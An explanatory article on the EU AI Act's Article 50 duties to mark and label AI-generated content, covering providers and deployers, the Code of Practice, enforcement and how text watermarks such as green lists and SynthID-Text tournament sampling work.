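# Mandatory labelling of AI-generated content under the EU AI Act, and the objection that it treats AI as an agent rather than a tool

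## What the EU AI Act requires and whom it binds

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, require companies that offer generative AI to make its output detectable as artificial. Professional users must disclose that deep fakes (fabricated images, audio or video that seem authentic) and some published text are AI-generated. Most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026.

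A policy officer at a charity might spend two weeks collecting figures, working out the argument and drafting a report on school meals, then have a chatbot rewrite it in clearer prose. If the chatbot is a recent version of Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, the rewritten text carries a watermark that readers cannot see. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the watermark is a pattern in choices between words that would serve about equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". Anyone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude took part, but cannot tell from the watermark whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) carried a warning that press teams using Claude only to clean up or translate their own releases could also stamp them with an AI signature.

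Critics object that labelling content as AI-generated credits the machine with work that a person conceived, directed and is responsible for. They see the chatbot as a tool, like a word processor, and argue that the law treats it as an agent.

### Two senses of "agent"

In that objection, "agent" has its philosophical meaning of something that acts on its own intentions and can be credited or blamed for what it does. In the software industry, an "AI agent" is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as booking a trip or handling correspondence. Software can be called an agent in this second sense whether or not it has intentions.

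The Act does not settle that question either. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Act Service Desk, the help desk of the European Commission (the EU's executive), does not treat AI agents, software that works with some independence, as a separate category, because the ordinary definition of an AI system covers them. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that AI agents that deal with people must disclose that they are artificial and identify "the person on whose behalf they are acting". Every duty in Article 50 falls on a person or an organisation, not on the system itself.

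### Article 50 in a law built on risk

The Act sorts AI systems by the risks they pose. It bans some practices, including most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It puts heavy requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 50 covers systems that pose what the Commission calls transparency risks. Systems outside these groups face few specific duties. A high-risk system can also fall under Article 50, and complying with Article 50 does not prove that a system is lawful.

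The European Commission lists the risks behind Article 50 as impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud, along with the damage these can do to democratic processes and public trust. All of them concern misleading an audience. The list does not include the question of who deserves credit for a piece of work.

*Article 50*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, places two duties on the provider, who offers the system, and two on the deployer, who uses it professionally.

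| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious; crime-fighting systems with legal authorisation, unless the public uses them to report offences |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial | Assistance with standard editing; no substantial change to the user's input; authorised crime-fighting |
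| 50(3) | Deployers of emotion recognition systems, or of systems that sort people by bodily traits | Inform the people exposed to the system | Crime-fighting systems that the law permits |
| 50(4) | Deployers who produce deep fakes, or text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that the content is artificially generated or manipulated | Authorised crime-fighting; text with human review or editorial control, for which someone holds editorial responsibility; a lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical deep fakes |

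Article 50(5) requires all of this information to be clear and distinguishable, to reach people at the latest at their first interaction or exposure, and to meet the applicable accessibility requirements. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a notice in the terms of use or under several layers of menus does not count. The Commission also takes first exposure to mean each person's first exposure, so if viewers are likely to join a video halfway through, a notice at the start is not enough and the deployer should repeat it later where possible.

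Marking, the provider's duty under Article 50(2), means putting a machine-readable sign of artificial origin into output. Labelling, the deployer's duty under Article 50(4), means telling people, visibly or audibly, that content is artificial. A deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark alone. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that people must be able to perceive a label without any special tool.

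The chatbot's rewrite of the school meals report carries a mark, but the report needs no label if someone at the charity has examined the substance of the text and the charity holds editorial responsibility for it. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) contrasts an article written entirely by AI, which may appear without a label, with an email that Claude merely proofread, which gets a mark. This is a fair description of the law's structure, since the mark depends on what the system did and the label on what people did afterwards. The claim about the proofread email is too strong, however. Anthropic explained a day later that the watermark is present only in words that Claude chooses, so a handful of corrections may leave too little to detect.

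### Providers, deployers and everyone else

A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A company that trains someone else's image generator on new data and offers the result under its own brand becomes the provider of the new system. A public authority that builds a chatbot for its own use is also a provider. Free and open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50, but the article does not cover those who make only components, such as a model without an application around it. In the school meals case, the provider is Anthropic.

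The charity is the deployer, meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. "Authority" means taking responsibility for the decision to use the system, how it is used, and its outputs, but does not require technical control. This bears on the tool objection because the definition already makes a person or organisation responsible for what the system produces.

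The policy officer herself is neither provider nor deployer. In the European Commission's reading, employees who work under an organisation's instructions are not separate deployers, and the organisation remains the deployer when it brings in freelancers to operate the system on its behalf. If an advertising agency is left to decide whether and how to use AI, and does use it, the agency is the deployer, not the company that commissioned the advertisement.

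The deployer's duties do not apply to personal use. The Commission's examples include students who have AI write their homework and individuals who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Exempting the latter leaves a wide gap in a rule that aims to protect the public from deception, though other laws may still apply to the person who posts a deep fake. The exemption does not cover anyone who regularly earns money from the activity or otherwise acts in a business or occupation. It also does not cover providers, so the company behind an image generator must still mark the file when someone makes a deep fake for a family Christmas card.

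Online platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers, so Article 50 does not require a platform that merely hosts a deep fake to label it. The Commission "strongly" encourages these platforms and broadcasters to preserve marks and labels, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may impose separate duties.

A provider outside the EU must comply if it places its system on the EU market or if people in the EU use the system's output, although incidental or unforeseeable use alone should not be enough. A deployer outside the EU must comply if it foresees that its content will circulate in the EU, and posting a deep fake on the open internet can be enough. In practice, the rule also affects content it does not cover, because Anthropic has no durable way to limit marking by region and so applies its watermark worldwide. A Canadian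 charity with the same habits as the one in the example would therefore have the same pattern in its text.

### From deep fakes to a duty to mark

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT made text generators widely known. Article 52 of the proposal, the forerunner of today's Article 50, required professional users to disclose deep fakes in image, audio or video form. It also set rules for interactive systems and emotion recognition. It had no labelling rule for AI-written text and did not require the makers of generative systems to mark their output.

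The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 extended the definition of a deep fake to include text. It would also have required disclosures to state that the content was artificial and, whenever possible, to name the person or company that had generated or manipulated it. During the negotiations that led to a political agreement in December 2023, lawmakers added the provider's marking duty and dropped the naming requirement. As a result, deployers must disclose that a deep fake is artificial, but not who directed the work. Critics who complain that labels leave out the human being may not know that lawmakers had the option of requiring a name.

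The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). The extension covered only that duty. A chatbot released in 2025 therefore had to tell people from August 2026 that they were talking to AI, but its provider had until December to mark the chatbot's text.

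The Act does not require anyone to go back and mark output or label deep fakes from before 2 August 2026. But the duty to label text applies when the text is published, so an article on a matter of public interest that an AI system generated in July 2026 and a website published in September needs a label unless the editorial exception applies.

The transition period has now ended. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, noted that its last day was also the first day of a new ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. During the transition, providers worked on their older products. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, for example, describes a programme to add watermarks to models that the company released before August. According to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report on a Chinese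 news site, common EU technical standards for marking were still being prepared when the deadline passed. In some situations, companies must therefore meet a binding duty before they know the exact standard. The same report describes a Polish AI office that has operated since 28 October and can inspect companies, order corrections and impose fines.

### Enforcement

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, handle most enforcement. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, including the best-known chatbots. According to the Commission, it also supervises AI systems built into the very largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office enforces the deployer's duties only where the deployer also made both the model and the system. A complaint about missing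 watermarks in Claude's output would therefore go to the AI Office, while one about an unlabelled deep fake in a shop's advertisement would go to a national authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions.

Authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules can complain, even if the breach did not affect them.

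A breach of Article 50 can cost up to EUR 15 million or, for a company, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of EUR 2 billion, the ceiling is EUR 60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of EUR 5 million risks at most EUR 150,000. When setting the actual fine, authorities must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, any negligence or intent, and the firm's cooperation. EU institutions face fines of up to EUR 750,000. As 凤凰网 pointed out, the figure of 7% of turnover applies to breaches of the Act's outright bans, though some press reports gave it as the penalty for unmarked content.

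### The weight of the Guidelines and the Code

Much of the detail above comes from the Commission's Guidelines of 20 July 2026, which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act, and a court could reject the Commission's view on, for example, personal deep fakes on social media. Authorities will probably follow the Guidelines in the meantime, since their stated purpose is to help authorities apply Article 50 consistently.

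The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is a voluntary set of measures that companies can adopt to show that they comply, with one section on marking for providers and another on labelling for deployers. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, six independent experts led the drafting from September 2025, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, and the Code appeared on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have since judged it adequate. If the Commission had found it inadequate, it could have set common rules for all providers and deployers instead.

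If a company signs the Code, supervisors will concentrate on whether the company keeps to it, and they may count its commitments in its favour when they set a fine. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance in some other way. The European Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's, point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

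The Commission also promotes the Code as a "legally certain" route, which overstates the certainty it offers. EU lawmakers wrote in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026), an overview by the law firm Orrick, likewise warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider could therefore, in principle, follow every measure in the Code and still lose a case about Article 50.

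Even so, the European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small and new companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the section on marking. By 18 November the total had reached 266, with 103 organisations signing the marking section and 219 signing the labelling section, so 56 had signed both.

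## The duty to put machine-readable marks in AI output

A provider has to mark a piece of output under Article 50(2) only if four conditions hold together. The European Commission sets them out in its Guidelines:

1. The product is an AI system.
2. It can generate or manipulate synthetic content.
3. The content is text, images, audio or video.
4. No exception applies.

Chatbots and image generators meet the first condition because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Systems meet the second condition if they create or alter content, but not if they only select, record or arrange it. The duty therefore does not cover a music service that picks songs for a playlist, a smart meter that logs electricity use, or an internal tool that extracts figures from company records and sorts them. If that tool also writes summaries of the records, it produces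 new content and the duty can apply.

For the third condition, text means a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read for its meaning. A video with sound needs marks in both the picture and the sound. Virtual reality counts as video, but the meshes that software uses to build a three-dimensional scene need no mark of their own.

The Act covers content that AI has manipulated as well as content it has generated, so it applies to content that is partly human. An altered photograph, for example, may still consist mostly of what the camera recorded. The Commission counts mixed human and AI content as synthetic if the system did more than standard editing. If the rule covered only content made entirely by AI, anyone could avoid it by adding a sentence of their own or leaving a corner of the picture untouched.

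Content can be "synthetic" in this sense however small the AI's share of it. If the policy officer writes nine paragraphs of a report and a chatbot writes the tenth, the report contains synthetic content, just as it would if the chatbot had written all of it from a one-line prompt. But the duty applies to the system's output, and *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on compliance with the Act, describes it as an obligation "at the system-output layer". The provider must therefore mark the tenth paragraph when the chatbot produces it, and Article 50(2) does not require the officer to mark anything when she pastes that paragraph into her report.

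### Output outside the duty

Source code and the explanatory comments in it need no mark. The European Commission reasons that Article 50(2) exists to help people recognise artificial content, while code is meant for computers to run. Programming is one of the main uses of generative AI, so this exempts a great deal of output. Very short output, including single words, image captions and button labels, is also exempt, as are messages between machines that no person sees. In film, animation, game and advertising production, the provider has to mark only the final output, not the material that circulates within the workflow.

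The Commission also exempts industrial and business-to-business systems that meet three conditions. Their output must be strictly technical, such as engineering designs or maintenance instructions. It must be intended only for a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the provider's and the deployer's organisations. It must also not be intended for outsiders, with safeguards such as access controls to prevent foreseeable misuse. Public and consumer-facing systems do not qualify, so a memo that an employee drafts with an ordinary chatbot still needs a mark even if it stays inside the organisation.

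The requirements are lighter for two other uses. An AI system inside a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, can use metadata (information attached to a file) as its only mark if the product prevents the output from leaving it. Content that a video game or virtual reality application generates in real time, and that nobody stores or passes on, may need no mark, but only if marking is not technically feasible and the players know that the content is artificial.

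The industrial exemption has a weaker legal basis than the rest because it is not among the three exceptions in Article 50(2). The Commission derives it from the principle of proportionality, and a court could decide that the Article does not allow it.

### The actions of AI agents

An AI agent that books a train ticket may write little for a person to read. It mostly sends requests to web servers and clicks buttons. Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, argued that the Act probably requires providers to label these actions too. The labels he describes are machine-readable, so they would count as marks under the Act.

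His argument starts from the word "outputs". The Act's definition of an AI system gives a non-exhaustive list of outputs that includes "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments", and a purchase or a click on a "like" button fits that description. Software also often represents an agent's actions as text, which Article 50(2) lists.

Chan worried most about automated likes and shares, which people may take for genuine opinion. He pointed to the GameStop episode, in which a stock's perceived popularity influenced people's decisions to trade it. Marking a web request could be as simple as adding the line "AI_generated: True" to the data the agent sends. A digital signature would let the recipient check which provider created the mark and whether anyone had changed it.

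Chan acknowledged that anyone who controls the request can delete the line, and that a platform that receives it may not show it to users. He added that a mark recording only AI involvement will give people little information if most online activity comes to involve AI. He would be more inclined to trust a video call from an agent if he could verify that someone he knows controls it, but Article 50 does not require that information.

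Eight months later the European Commission took the opposite view. If an agent's action results in text, images, audio or video that people can perceive, the provider must mark that content. The provider does not have to mark web requests, browser actions or intermediate steps such as the model's reasoning.

The wording allows Chan's reading, because the Article requires marks in "the outputs of the AI system" and does not limit them to content. The Commission's reading suits most of what agents do, since nobody reads a request to a weather service, but it works poorly for automated likes. Users see the total number of likes, though not the request that registers each one. Under that reading, an agent's paragraph-long comment under a political post needs a mark, while its like on the same post does not, although the like may do as much to suggest that people agree.

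### Standard editing and substantial changes

The exception for standard editing covers preparing existing content for publication, such as making small changes to grammar, readability or format. A second exception applies if the system does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission treats the two exceptions together and gives examples of what does and does not qualify.

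| Type of content | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Spelling and grammar correction; minor stylistic polishing; translation; transcription of conversations | Summaries; paraphrasing or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Images | Minor cropping and colour correction; removal of red-eye; blurring of faces; deletion of backgrounds; turning black and white into colour | Adding, removing or replacing people or objects so that the meaning changes; replacing a face; altering body shape or skin colour |
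| Audio and video | Noise reduction; limited stabilisation; a synthetic voice that lets a person with a disability communicate | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice; realistic video of events that did not happen |

The two entries on synthetic voices show that the same voice-cloning technology needs a mark when it makes someone appear to say something they didn't say, but not when it conveys what a disabled person wants to say.

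Surprisingly, the Commission groups translation with spellchecking as a minor alteration of text, even though the system chooses practically every word of a translation. The test must therefore be whether the content still means what the user's original meant, not how many words the machine chose. That is closer to the critics' idea of a tool than they tend to acknowledge.

It is harder to tell whether a rewrite needs a mark. According to the Commission, editing stops being standard when a material change affects the content's "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style could be enough. But its example of a rewrite that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning". If a chatbot turns the policy officer's stiff draft into lively prose without changing her argument, the result fits the first description but arguably not the second.

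The wording of the Act supports marking such a rewrite. The second exception applies only if the system substantially alters neither "the input data" nor "the semantics thereof", and a system that replaces most of the officer's sentences has altered the input even if her meaning survives. By the same reasoning, translations would need marks too, but the Commission says they do not. It calls for a case-by-case assessment of substantial changes, so a cautious provider will mark the rewrite.

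Both exceptions apply to what the system does in each use, not to the product as a whole. A provider must mark the summaries its chatbot writes but need not mark a letter in which the chatbot only corrected a few commas. Providers may still mark exempt text.

### Marks that people can check

Article 50(2) requires providers to make their output both machine-readable as artificial and detectable. The European Commission reads "detectable" to mean that providers must give people who may come across the content a way to check it, so a mark without a working detector does not comply. The detector has to return a result that a person can understand.

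Article 50(5) requires that people be informed by the time they are first exposed to the content, but they cannot see a hidden mark without a detector. For marks, the Commission therefore interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone who wants to check the content opens the detector. This strains the ordinary meaning of the words, but taking them literally would require a visible label on all content with a hidden mark, and Article 50(4) requires labels for only some content.

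The Act sets four quality requirements for marks and detectors, taken together:

- Effective: the detector finds the provider's marks and enables people to tell the system's output from other content.
- Reliable: it does so accurately under normal conditions, across the range of content that the system produces.
- Robust: it remains accurate after ordinary changes to the content and after deliberate attacks.
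- Interoperable: it works together with other providers' tools, so that people can detect AI content whichever marking technique a provider chose.

A detector that recognises an original image but not a screenshot of it is reliable but not robust. If it also recognises the screenshot, but a fact-checker has to know which company's detector to use, it still falls short on interoperability.

Providers have to meet these requirements only as far as is technically feasible. They must consider the type of content, the cost of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which does not have to include the latest experimental research. Feasibility is an objective standard, so a start-up cannot cite its own lack of engineers as a reason not to comply. Providers must also update their methods as the technology improves.

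This limit matters because, according to the IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, no technical solution currently meets all four requirements. The law requires the best marking that the available technology reasonably allows, so a provider does not break it merely because some marks fail.

### What the Code of Practice requires of providers

To meet the duty, companies that sign the provider section of the European Commission's Code of Practice commit to marking images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata attached to the file and an invisible watermark in the content itself. The metadata can carry more information but is easy to remove, so the watermark, which is harder to remove, serves as a backup.

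The Code does not specify a technology for the signed metadata. The IPTC considers that only C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, meets the criteria. A provider may also keep records of its output, or "fingerprints" that a database can match, but neither is sufficient on its own. Signatories may replace the two layers with a different technique if they can prove to the authorities that it works at least as well.

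The European Commission's Code has special rules for text. It distinguishes free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, from text in a file format that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or Word document. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (the units in which language models process text), or roughly 150 English words, doesn't need a watermark either, because current techniques cannot reliably mark such a short passage. The drafters expect the threshold to fall as techniques improve.

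The 200-token threshold is much higher than the Guidelines' exclusion for very short output, such as single words and captions. A 100-word paragraph is therefore within Article 50(2), but a signatory can leave it unmarked in a chat window. This exception is based on technical feasibility, and it means that a large share of everyday chatbot answers will be within Article 50(2) but can go unmarked.

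#### Removal of marks

Signatories must ban the intentional removal of metadata marks in their terms of use or documentation. For free and open-source systems, a notice in the documentation that recommends leaving the marks in place is enough. Where technically feasible, signatories must also preserve metadata already in files that users upload for further processing. They may not sell or promote tools whose purpose is to defeat marks. The required ban on removal covers only metadata, so it does not stop users from editing a text so heavily that the watermark disappears. Such editing would be hard to tell from ordinary writing.

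#### Detection

The European Commission's Code requires detection tools to be free in principle. A provider with fewer than one million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but it may never charge regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society organisations. The general public must have access to the tool if they might encounter the content.

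The main exception is for watermarks in free-form text, where providers may for now restrict detection to verified experts with a legitimate need, because these watermarks are less reliable and a detector may mislead people. Journalists and universities can qualify, but a reader who wonders about the school meals report may not qualify, even though the stated purpose of the duty is to help people like her.

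A detector's result must state, where feasible, whether it rests on metadata, a watermark or some other method. Providers may add an estimate of how much of the content the AI system produced and where it made changes. Because this estimate is optional, the Code gives a user who wrote most of a text no right to a result that reflects her share. The detector's operator must delete the uploaded content immediately after checking it.

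For the moment, someone with an unknown image may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can do this in several ways:

- a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector;
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that identifies the detector to use;
- a shared detector that a group of signatories runs and others can join;
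- another solution that works comparably well.

*EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields of the changes between drafts, notes that the second draft still made a publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video a separate requirement. In the final Code, it is one option among several.

#### Testing

Signatories must test their marks and detectors before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards. The tests must cover ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing or printing and scanning, as well as deliberate attempts to remove or forge a mark. Signatories use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and using outside experts is voluntary.

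*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) warns that marking could turn into a "compliance ritual", because Article 50 does not require evaluation under a shared protocol, independent audits, or detection through interfaces outside the companies' control. The European Commission's Code reduces that risk somewhat, since authorities can demand documentation and access to the tools, and independent researchers can use the detectors without limits on volume. But two companies could still report similar error rates after quite different tests, and outsiders would struggle to compare the results.

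### One draft, four requests

Suppose the policy officer gives her own 600-word draft on school meals to a chatbot whose provider has signed the Code. She makes four separate requests, each starting from the original draft.

| Request | Does Article 50(2) require a mark? | What the provider must do under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling | No, this is standard editing | Nothing |
| Translate it into French | No, the Commission lists translation as exempt | Nothing |
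| Summarise it in 100 words | Yes | No watermark, because the text is under 200 tokens; signed metadata if she exports it as a PDF or Word file |
| Rewrite it fully, with a new style, structure and emphasis | Yes | A watermark; signed metadata as well if she exports it as a PDF or Word file |

The translation needs no mark, even though it runs to several hundred machine-generated words. The 100-word summary falls within the duty, though in a chat window it will probably carry no mark either. If the officer asked for 250 words instead, the summary would pass the threshold and the provider would have to watermark it.

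The fourth result assumes that the rewrite changes what the draft conveys. If the chatbot only made her sentences flow better, the provider could argue for an exemption, though the uncertainty described above would remain. The officer's two weeks of research do not change any of the four answers, but the more of the substance of her work the system leaves intact, the stronger the case for an exemption.

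The order of requests can also matter. If she exports the full rewrite as a marked Word file and uploads it to another signatory's translation tool, that company should preserve the metadata where it can, even though translation alone needs no mark.

### Image generators before the duty applied

Marking was far from standard practice when the Act was new. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators. Most came from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The researchers made at least two images with each system, one from the neutral prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for a deep fake of Donald Trump at McDonald's. If a system blocked the second request, they asked for an image of a flood in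 Maastricht. They then read the documentation and any public code, inspected the files' metadata and ran the available detectors.

Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) put some form of machine-readable mark in their images, but five of those marked only some images. The other 14, or 28% of all the systems, marked all of their images. The researchers may have missed undisclosed watermarks, and saving images from systems without a download button may have removed some metadata.

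Rijsbosch and colleagues found marks in eight of ten systems from large companies that ran their own models, the highest share of any group, and in two of ten systems on Hugging Face. Marks often failed to carry over when a smaller company built an app on someone else's model. This matters for enforcement because the company behind the app is the provider. It may rely on a mark from the model's developer, but it is responsible if that mark is missing.

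Twelve systems used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks. Only Google's Gemini used both, and its metadata did not follow the C2PA standard. Hardly any provider in the sample would therefore have met the two-layer standard that the Code later set. Nine systems added a visible label to their images, but only four of those, or 8% of the sample, did not let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

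In the 2025 tests, ChatGPT's images had C2PA metadata but no watermark that the researchers could find. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that OpenAI now combines C2PA metadata with SynthID, a watermark that Google developed, and offers a service for checking images. Google also embeds SynthID in its newer image models. But these are two of the largest providers, and both already marked their images in 2025. The low overall figure came mostly from small apps and shared models, and better marking at OpenAI and Google doesn't show that those have caught up.

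## How marks in text and files work and what they can show

An image generator can hide a watermark in millions of pixels, but a chat answer is only a string of characters, so a text watermark has to lie in the choice of words.

### How a language model picks its next token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

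A model completing "The weather today was cold and", for example, might give "grey" and "overcast" a good chance each and "sugary" almost none, so someone who asks the same question twice may get different words. In other places only one word fits, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

Researchers call text high-entropy where many tokens would fit and low-entropy where one token is nearly certain. A watermark needs high-entropy text because it works by influencing which token is chosen.

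### A green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that is easy to follow. Before each draw, the software takes four steps:

1. It runs the previous token through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
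3. It adds a fixed bonus to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

The lists change with the previous token, so "grey" can be green in one sentence and red in the next. Readers therefore can't identify the model's text by looking for one overused word. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the bonus of 2 that the researchers used in their main illustration raises the green word's chance from 50% to 88%. A word with a 99.9% chance keeps at least 99.3% even if it is red, so the model still writes "Obama" after "Barack".

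Anyone who knows the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the lists later and count the green tokens, without access to the model. Text from any other source should contain roughly the expected share of green tokens. As *BiMark* (2025), a paper on a later watermark, explains, this is because chance decides whether each token is green. The detection score measures how far a text departs from that expectation:

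z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and g is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the usual size of a chance fluctuation. A score above 4 should occur in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts.

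With g at 0.5, a 200-token text needs 129 green tokens to score above 4. The marked texts in the researchers' test averaged about 160, and the detector found 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed were low-entropy, typically passages in which the model repeated human writing from its training data.

The formula for the false-positive rate is approximate, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports more false positives than the formula predicts. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token each time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

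### What the score measures

Suppose that g is 0.5 and that 60% of the tokens a model chooses are green, or 55% in dry factual text, where the model has less freedom. Four quite different texts then get the same score.

| Text | Tokens (T) | Expected green tokens | Actual green tokens (G) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage written wholly by the model | 200 | 100 | 120 | 20 / 7.07 = 2.83 |
| Human draft, half of it rewritten by the model | 800 | 400 | 440 | 40 / 14.14 = 2.83 |
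| Human draft, a quarter of it rewritten by the model | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,680 | 80 / 28.28 = 2.83 |
| Dry factual text written wholly by the model | 800 | 400 | 440 | 40 / 14.14 = 2.83 |

In the half-rewritten draft, 240 of the model's 400 tokens are green, as are 200 of the human's 400. The total is 440, the same as for the factual text, which the model wrote entirely. A detector that uses only the total cannot distinguish the two texts.

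About 1 in 430 unmarked texts would score 2.83 or higher by chance. A detector that accepts 1% false positives would flag all four texts, while one with a threshold of 4 would flag none.

The scores coincide because evidence accumulates with length. If the model's bias towards green tokens stays constant, z is proportional to the share of tokens the model generated, multiplied by the square root of the text's length. A text four times as long therefore needs only half the share to reach the same score. So z measures the strength of the statistical evidence that the model was involved, not how much of the text it generated or how much the human's work mattered. The policy officer's two weeks of research on school meals do not enter the formula. According to an article from the think tank CEPA, a watermark "cannot show who did the thinking behind it".

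Scoring passages separately gives somewhat more information. If the model rewrote only the second half of the 800-token draft, that half alone scores 4.0, and the first half should score about 0. This is one way to estimate the AI's share of a text, which the Code of Practice mentions as optional. It works badly if the rewritten sentences are scattered, because each short passage contains little evidence. Even a perfectly accurate result would show only which words the model chose.

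### SynthID-Text

Claude does not use the green-list scheme. Anthropic says its watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Some early commentary assumed that Claude used a green list. For example, United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* inferred this from the published research and labelled it as speculation.

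*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called tournament sampling. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a seed. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. It then draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. The token with the higher score wins each match, and the software breaks ties at random.

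Three rounds need eight candidates. Suppose the draw for "The weather today was cold and" produces four copies of "grey", three of "overcast" and one of "windy".

| Round | Words that score 1 | Matches | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | overcast, windy | grey–overcast, grey–windy, grey–grey, overcast–overcast | overcast, windy, grey, overcast |
| 2 | grey | overcast–grey, windy–overcast | grey, overcast (after a tie) |
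| 3 | overcast | grey–overcast | overcast |

The model writes "overcast". In another sentence, the preceding words would be different, so the scores would be too, and "grey" might win. "Sugary" can win only if it is first drawn as a candidate, based on the model's own probabilities.

The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would require drawing over a billion candidates for every token. That would be impractical, so a more efficient version works on the whole set of probabilities at once. In one test, this version increased the time per token by 0.57%.

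To check a text, the detector recomputes each token's score in every round and averages the scores. Because 0s and 1s are equally common, unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages higher. As with green lists, detection is easier when the text is long and could be worded in many ways. Dathathri and colleagues add that the choice of next token tends to vary less in larger and more advanced models, which leaves less room for a watermark. The conclusion from the worked example also holds here, because the average for a whole text can include both the model's words and a person's.

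#### What "non-distortionary" means

A watermark is non-distortionary, in the weakest sense, if each token is as likely to appear as it would be without the watermark, averaged over all possible seeds. Suppose the model gives "grey" a 90% chance and "overcast" 10%. The table compares a single tournament round with a green list that has a bonus of 2.

| What the seed does | How often | Chance of "grey" in the tournament | Chance of "grey" with the green list |
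|---|---|---|---|
| Treats both words alike | Half the time | 90% | 90% |
| Favours "grey" | A quarter | 99% | 98.5% |
| Favours "overcast" | A quarter | 81% | 54.9% |
| Average | | 90% | 83.4% |

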